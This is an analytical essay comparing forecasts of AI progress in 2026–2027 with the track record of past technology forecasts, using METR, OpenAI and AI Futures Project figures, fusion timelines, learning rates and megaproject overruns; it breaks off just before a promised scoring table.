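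The companies' own figures show that AI is doing a lot of the work. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. People still supplied most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, reports that staff working on safety and the later stages of training credited humans with all the main ideas behind their part of OpenAI's latest models.

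METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect of better AI directly in a small experiment. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, but the experiment was a pilot with a single task that suits AI well.

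The most influential estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It based this partly on an index combining many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

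Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such answers are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But both figures could be right. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes them 12 times as fast at the other half. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its old time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast.

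Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, which makes some critics doubt that it can act as a check on the company.

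There are also reasons to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. OpenAI's version of the same kind of index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, compared with an outside estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That is 17 percent faster, which doesn't look like a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ from METR's.

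### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had been trying to turn such measurements into dates. It first used METR's time horizons, but in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged a serious weakness in them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The dates above for a working month and a working year have the same problem, because they predict when an AI will reach a test score, and it isn't clear what an AI with that score could do.

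In November the group based its forecasts mainly on METR's Anthropic report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures, since 80 percent of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates for the AI researcher:

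| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

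The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just made a bad forecast. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, which then happened. The forecasters kept the few runs that had produced the speed-up and used them to predict what happens next, while they were still trying to work out why the model as a whole was wrong.

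Fusion forecasters repeatedly had to push their dates back, whereas AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A forecast that one report can shift this much could shift back just as easily. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who had expected a speed-up, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though "not so far under".

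### Errors in the measurements

AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as METR put it in the full title of its November update. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that version. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. Results had also become more sensitive to how METR analyzed them. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive, since having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

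These errors change the forecast dates less than they seem to. The top of Lee's range is 13 times the bottom, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, AI goes from the bottom to the top in just over a year. The bigger danger is that the trend could change without anyone noticing for several months.

Witkin raises a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR accepts part of this. Its tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and few of them penalize mistakes. Its human testers also lack the background that someone doing the job would have.

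### Checkable work and open-ended work

AI companies train their models partly by letting them try a problem, checking the answer and reinforcing what worked. This method favors coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in those two fields and warned that the finding may not apply to other fields.

For its November update, METR gave models open-ended tasks such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks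 from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Naam quantifies this objection. He estimates that on real work inside AI companies, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, and he says the gap is widening.

OpenAI's figures suggest that both sides are partly right. Its agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks also rose between March and October, from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures and those for two-to-four-hour tasks gives a rough estimate of how the horizon changed:

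| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Length at 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This fit uses only two points for each month, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. But it matches Naam's 16 minutes, and it shows agents getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, but it was only about one-twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Much of that gap could come from the human testers' lack of background, since Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster.

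Low reliability mainly limits how AI can be used. A company that wants to leave AI unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80 percent, but a researcher can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. AI's lack of judgment also affects the forecast dates. If AI can't choose which research ideas are worth pursuing, it can speed up human researchers but not replace them, and the 2027 forecasts will be wrong.

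### Chips, power and a deliberate slowdown

A shortage of chips or electricity would affect the dates directly. In the earlier example, where researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. To go faster, they would need more chips or need to learn more from each experiment. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

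Twelve months covers most of the AI Futures Project's window but is little help in forecasting 2028 or later. Judging by OpenAI's spending, demand could quickly exceed supply. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up 62 percent in a month. If that growth continued for a year, the figure would be about $780,000 a day.

Developers could also slow down on purpose. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had suggested a measure that could help companies agree on a pace. But Anthropic finished training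 another internal model in September or October.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that governments and companies won't intervene to slow AI development substantially. The dates in the 1976 fusion plan also depended on political decisions, but they required governments to act, by continuing to fund the research.

A slowdown could also delay public use of AI without delaying its development much. METR found that Anthropic already had three internal models better than anything it had released. If companies kept their best models for their own research, the public would get them later, but the models could still help build their successors.

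## How often feasible technologies arrive late

People who expect AI to arrive late and people who think it is a different kind of case disagree first about which past technologies to compare it with. Forecasters call the comparison group a reference class and use its record as a starting estimate for a new case. If 60 of 100 similar building projects ran late, a forecaster would start with a 60 percent chance that a new project will run late, then adjust for anything unusual about it.

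We can estimate how often feasible technologies arrive late only from cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Fusion power, flying cars and molecular nanotechnology don't qualify, because people pick them as examples for being late.

### Three late technologies out of a hundred

Suppose engineers predicted when 100 technologies that physics allows would arrive. The table compares a world in which 10 of them arrived late with a world in which 90 did.

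| | 10 of 100 late | 90 of 100 late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that three technologies drawn at random are all late | 0.07 percent | 73 percent |
| Chance that someone looking for three late technologies can find them | 100 percent | 100 percent |

If three technologies drawn at random had all arrived late, that would be strong evidence for the second world, where delays are more common, because the result is almost 1,000 times likelier there. But a writer who looks for late technologies will find them in either world, and could even produce the same list. The three cases can show that technologies physics allows may still arrive late, and their histories help explain why, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how common delays are.

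Optimists make the reverse mistake of picking successes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noted that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with one side listing old forecasts that look prescient and the other listing failures. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a note supporting a report on AI forecasting, lists successes, such as powered flight, antibiotics and nuclear power, that took an average of 78 years. The note cuts one of its estimates to a third to allow for having picked only successes, but the size of the cut is a guess because nobody had counted the failures.

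### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

A better method is to score every forecast in an old collection. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as right if its average rating was 2 or lower.

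*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that experts judged about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts to have come true. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the list alone and judged 49 percent correct and another 25 percent close. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, so they seem to have been badly overconfident.

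*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. A forecast passed only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. Homi Bhabha's 20-year fusion forecast, for example, would have an allowance of six years, so fusion would have had to arrive between 1969 and 1981. Forecasts of up to ten years passed 38 to 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent.

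A technology that takes 13 years instead of 20 also fails the test, so these figures are weaker evidence that technologies arrive late than they seem. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Their comparison may still understate delays, because nobody can measure the full delay of something that hasn't happened yet, such as fusion power.

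The third study used a much more lenient test. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them. A forecast was correct if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts got partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

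Under these rules, the 1924 headline "Flying Autos in 20 Years" might count as a success, since Harold Pitcairn's roadable autogiro flew in 1936. Kott and Perconti also removed any conditions the forecasters had attached. Without its conditions, the 1976 fusion plan's main target would be a prediction of a demonstration plant by 1998, and it would score zero.

The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many predicted technologies were late or never came. The estimate for Fye and colleagues is based on the assumption that half the misses at each range were late.

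| Study | What counted as right | Result | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Average expert rating of 2 or better | About 45% right | About 55% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years | Within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% right | About 31% |
| Fye and colleagues, over 10 years | Within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% right | About 43% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 | About 24% |

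Between a quarter and a little over half of the forecasts were too early. The range is wide partly because the studies set different standards and some forecasts were easier than others. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build a good record by predicting nearly certain things, and that these old forecasters seldom said how confident they were. He also commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too.

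Vague predictions mostly go unscored. A judge today could mark a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 as right or wrong. In a related study for the US Defense Department, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

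### Computing and everything else

All three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than others. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed scored an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Sensors scored 0.95, while weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots but could not explain it from their data.

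Albright's explanation was that computing power and cost were already following steady trends in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. This fits another finding by Fye and colleagues, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

This pattern supports the view that AI is a different kind of case. Fusion reactors, flying cars and molecular assemblers are all physical machines, the group with the poorer record. AI belongs mostly with computing, and forecasters can extend measured trends such as METR's time horizons.

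But computing's record should count only partly in AI's favor. Satellite broadcasting and office computers were much more modest goals than a machine that can do anything a person can. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast about AI was also a computing forecast, and it failed. Self-driving cars depend on software too, and they arrived years late.

### How far away fusion has seemed

Fusion has a reputation for always being 30 years away, which suggests that its forecasters don't learn from missed dates. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting 45 statements, published between 1985 and 2022, about how long fusion would take.

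In straight-line fits to the data, the expected wait for a demonstration plant fell by 2.5 years per decade, and the wait for a commercial plant fell by 4.3. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two figures.) The paper treats this as progress, but if the forecasts had been on schedule, each wait would have shortened by ten years per decade. The expected date of a demonstration plant was therefore receding by about seven and a half years every decade, and that of a commercial plant by nearly six. Neither slope is statistically significant, so the data don't rule out that the wait stayed constant, as in the joke about fusion.

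A curve fits better. The table uses the waits it gives for a demonstration plant and adds the dates they imply.

| Year of statement | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion power slipped by 19 years in the first decade and about ten in the second, then held steady. That would be good news for fusion if the data were better. Many of the 45 entries only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. One entry, counted as a forecast of 50 years, is a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. The most recent entries include the hopes of fusion companies, and Takeda told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that he co-founded one.

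The plasma physicist Peter Turchi remembers a different pattern from his 60 years in the field. The expected wait for a reactor grew with the age of the research programs, from 10 years when they were 10 years old to 30 years when they were 30. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) adds that people used to tell the 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Nobody tells it about those engines anymore, so a list of technologies known for being late will leave them out.

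### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. He didn't know which element would do this, but in late 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and in December 1942 Szilard was part of the team that ran the first reactor, in Chicago.

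Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew, which used far more energy than they released. His forecast failed because he didn't know about a mechanism that made the task easier, just as Bhabha's failed because he didn't know about the turbulence that made fusion harder.

On October 9, 1903, after a well-funded American flying machine had fallen into the Potomac, the *New York Times* suggested that a working airplane might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Even Wilbur Wright, who was close to solving the problem, had been wrong by almost half a century. He later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years.

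These stories are as selective as those about flying cars. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) gives a fairer comparison, using predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change. Expertise hardly improved accuracy. On Wise's evidence, a forecaster who always says "not yet" is no more likely to be right than one who predicts a breakthrough, though the first may sound more careful.

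### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of predictions, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
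| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

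The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but still forecast progress that was too slow. Todd was more bullish than most but had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Company leaders were the main exception. Todd estimates that what they expected within 6 months took 6 to 18 months. Progress has also run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of an unusually fast takeoff. So the most aggressive forecasts were somewhat early, even though nearly everyone else underestimated the pace of progress. This matters for the 2027 dates from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario.

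The results in the table are less independent than they look, because faster progress than expected would be enough for most of them to beat the forecasts. They also cover only 18 months, which is a short period to judge. The table includes test scores, mathematics and sales, but not employment or economic output. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on those by now.

Todd says he gave too much weight to the older record when forecasting AI progress. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

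### A starting estimate, and when to drop it

No study has counted how many feasible technologies arrive late, because researchers score forecasts, and one technology can have dozens. In the collections of forecasts that have been scored, about a quarter to a little over half of the predicted technologies came late or never, and this range is the best available estimate. Computing's better record should lower the odds that AI will be late, while its unusually ambitious goal should raise them. About even odds of being late are therefore a defensible starting point for a dated forecast of human-level AI. Someone who starts at 90 percent because of fusion and flying cars is considering only technologies that failed to arrive on time.

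Sometimes a forecaster has no date to start from. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treats each year of research as an attempt that might succeed. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, then under his preferred settings the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is equivalent to setting X at 2. It matches Turchi's pattern almost exactly: after 30 years of failure, it gives a 50 percent chance of success within the next 31. But it implies that AI researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in 1956, their first year. Davidson thought a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was more reasonable, based partly on how other ambitious research fields had done. After 65 years of failure through the end of 2020, researchers had a 20 percent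 chance of building AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule, and a 4 percent chance with X at 300.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines* called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much work might be needed. A more serious limit is that X, which affects the result more than anything else in the formula, is largely a guess. Past failure matters surprisingly little. With X at 300, 65 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. Decades of failure alone therefore don't justify an estimate as low as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent for 2043, which needs support from evidence about AI itself.

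Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do. To see how quickly that evidence should change the estimate, suppose that a forecast implies a series of checkpoints. AI has an 80 percent chance of reaching each one on time if the forecast is on track, and a 40 percent chance if AI is going to be late. Each checkpoint reached on time then doubles the odds that the forecast is on track. The table shows how this changes the estimates of a skeptic and a neutral forecaster.

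| Checkpoints reached in a row | Skeptic's chance that the forecast is on track | Neutral forecaster's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| One | 33% | 67% |
| Three | 67% | 89% |
| Five | 89% | 97% |

Missing a checkpoint would change the odds more than reaching one, cutting them to a third. Either way, the starting estimate hardly matters after about five checkpoints. New AI models come out every few months, so a forecaster could see that many in a year or two. In fusion, ITER's next big checkpoint is its first operation, planned for 2034. Until then, the record of past forecasts deserves much more weight.

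The 80 and 40 percent figures are invented, and real checkpoints are seldom independent. If one better model raises five test scores together, those scores are closer to one checkpoint than to five. Checkpoints also have to measure what the forecast is about. Forecasters who used fusion's triple product as a checkpoint would have grown steadily more confident until 1995, because it measured the plasma and not the cost of the next machine. Test scores are likewise a poor guide to when hospitals will use AI.

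## What makes some technologies develop faster than others

The even odds of a technology arriving late are an average over technologies that develop very differently. Solar cells and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the cost per watt of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation, while electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. If a forecaster in 1960 could have told which one would improve by examining the two technologies, similar signs might help forecast AI.

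### Five features to look for

Engineers learn by trying things, so technologies tend to develop faster when trials are quick and cheap. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours. In fusion, every run of a tokamak is expensive, so good data are limited, according to MIT's *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*. ITER (2026) contrasts fusion's limited data with the huge quantities of existing text, images and code that AI learned from. Testing a new fusion design is slower still, because it means building a new machine.

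The size of a technology's smallest useful unit also affects how fast it develops. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, contrasts "granular" technologies, which come in small, cheap units that manufacturers can copy, with "lumpy" ones, which come in large, expensive units that can't be divided. A single solar panel is useful on a roof, but a tokamak has to be big to hold its heat, so its smallest useful unit is probably a whole power station. Small units give engineers more practice for the same money, and Wilson argues that granular technologies spread faster, carry less risk and improve more quickly.

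Some machines are useless until every part works. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, points out that a 95 percent complete reactor produces no electricity. Japan began building the Monju reactor in 1986 and opened it in 1995, but a fire shut it down within months. The government gave up on it in 2016, after spending $12 billion on a plant that is said to have generated electricity for one hour.

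How tightly the parts of a technology depend on one another may matter more than how many there are. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) studies this with a simple model. Each part has a cost between 0 and 1. In each trial, an engineer changes one part, which gives it a new random cost, and keeps the change only if the total cost falls. Once a part's cost is down to 0.1, only one in 10 attempts to change it lowers the cost further. If changing that part also changes two others that cost 0.1 each, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 trials.

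In the long run, if each change affects d parts, the total number of trials has to grow by a factor of 2^d to halve the cost:

| Parts affected by each change | Growth in total trials needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost when total trials double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |

In this model, a machine with thousands of independent parts eventually improves at the same percentage rate as one with ten. But the part that improves most slowly comes to account for most of the cost, so a single part can hold back the whole design.

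A technology also develops faster if people will pay for early versions. Solar cells cost $256 a watt in 1956, far too much for a house, but two years later they powered a satellite, which had few other ways to get electricity. Fusion has no such customer. 1cfe notes in *Space Sector vs. Fusion Sector* that rocket companies had buyers waiting, whereas fusion plants will have to compete with cheap electricity from other sources. AI companies already have paying customers.

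Finally, engineers can experiment freely only if failure does little harm. The satellite company Planet Labs lost 26 satellites when a rocket exploded in 2014, but each cost less than a million dollars and took a few months to build, so the company quickly replaced them. A nuclear plant, however, is too expensive and dangerous to build quickly and then redesign after seeing what goes wrong, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg's *How Big Things Get Done* quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Flying cars have a similar problem because a crash can kill people.

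### How the learning rate works

The usual measure of how fast a product gets cheaper is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. After n doublings at a learning rate r, the unit cost is (1 − r)^n times the original. McNerney and colleagues give 20 percent as a typical rate. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11 percent of the original, compared with about 60 percent at a learning rate of 5 percent.

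Doubling cumulative production ten times, starting from a single unit, means building 1,024 units. A solar factory easily makes that many panels, but a builder who finishes one power plant per decade would need more than 10,000 years. After a century, that builder would have ten plants, or 3.3 doublings. If the cost per plant fell 20 percent with each doubling, it would have dropped by only about half. At 5 percent per doubling, it would have dropped by 16 percent.

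Researchers have recently estimated a learning rate for fusion, using a method that grew out of work on other energy technologies. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) compared 12 low-carbon technologies and argued that some get cheaper faster because their designs are simpler and need less customization. According to Malhotra's university, IIT Delhi, highly complex technologies are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers refine them slowly. If every site needs a different design, builders can apply less of what they learned at the last one.

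In March 2026 Schmidt and colleagues at ETH Zurich applied this approach to fusion by asking experts to rate fusion plants on size, complexity and customization. They estimated a learning rate of 2 to 8 percent, compared with industry estimates of 8 to 20 percent, according to Flanakin's *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?*, a post sympathetic to the industry. The table also lists the rates the post gives for other technologies.

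| Technology | Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion plants, low estimate | 2% | 82% of the original |
| Fusion plants, high estimate | 8% | 43% |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 28% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 11% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 7% |

In IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Lingxi Tang, first author of the study, said it was the first to give an evidence-backed range for fusion. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has built a fusion plant. Bob Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, objected that the researchers hadn't contacted him or anyone else building a machine. He said his company had cut the cost of every component, and that plant costs would depend on how quickly companies could manufacture and install them.

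Mumgaard is right that the number of plants matters as well as the learning rate. In *Scaling from research to reality*, Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to put thousands of plants on the grid by 2050. Reaching 2,000 would mean doubling the number built about 11 times, which would cut the cost per plant by 20 percent at the low estimate of the learning rate and by 60 percent at the high one. Whether that would be enough depends on the price of the first plant, which nobody knows.

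### How well past trends predict costs

Farmer and Lafond tested how far ahead cost trends are useful. They collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked past dates and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average change over the five years before each date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

In one model of technological progress, a technology's cost changes by a steady percentage each year plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. The model predicted quite well how quickly forecast errors would grow, though at the longest ranges progress was slightly slower than forecast. Chips improved much faster than most other products. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year and that of computer memory by 36 percent, while solar modules fell by 10 percent and Danish wind turbines by 4 percent.

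Farmer and Lafond also forecast solar prices from 2013, when modules cost 82 cents per watt. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10 percent a year but gave a 5 percent chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030. Their formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to about $1.13. Each end of that range is about 20 years of progress from the middle at solar's usual pace.

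For transistors, the same calculation gives an error of only about six years. Transistor costs varied more from year to year, but they fell so quickly that a large error in the predicted cost meant only a small error in the predicted date. Rapid progress therefore makes dates easier to forecast, as long as the trend continues and the quantity being measured is the one that matters.

Farmer and Lafond's sample is a poor guide to technologies that nobody sells yet. They chose technologies mainly because data were available, then dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear power. Fusion power, flying cars and molecular nanotechnology have no long price record to extend. A learning rate describes how a product gets cheaper after someone starts making it, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how long it will take to make the first one.

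### Large projects and late projects

Flyvbjerg's database of about 16,000 projects in 136 countries gives some evidence about size and complexity. The average cost overruns in the table come from Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, and the average project sizes come from a separate analysis in Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*.

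| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 120% | 987 MW |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 1,865 MW |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% | 710 MW |
| Wind | 13% | 35 MW |
| Solar | 1% | 39 MW |

A different group of researchers also found that nuclear projects were the riskiest and solar the safest, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the average fossil fuel plant was 20 times as large as the average wind project and had almost the same overrun. Flyvbjerg considers modularity more important, which means building something large out of many identical pieces, so that builders get better with each one.

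Overruns measure how far a project missed its estimate, and a builder can avoid them by starting with a high estimate. They explain only a small part of fusion's delay. Nuclear plants took an average of 65 percent longer to build than planned. With the same overrun, a ten-year fusion project would take 16 and a half years, but fusion is already about half a century behind Homi Bhabha's forecast.

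AI forecasters can't assume that software projects will be quick and cheap. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared information technology with 22 other kinds of project and found that it had the most extreme overruns. In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival reports that only 41 percent of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear projects. But 18 percent of the IT projects went more than 50 percent over, and the average overrun among those was 453 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that hasty decisions and custom-built systems are to blame. For example, building a national health records system that has to replace everything at once is more like building a reactor than a phone app.

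### Scoring the five technologies

The table applies the five features to the three late technologies, solar cells and AI. The scores are rough judgments, not measurements.

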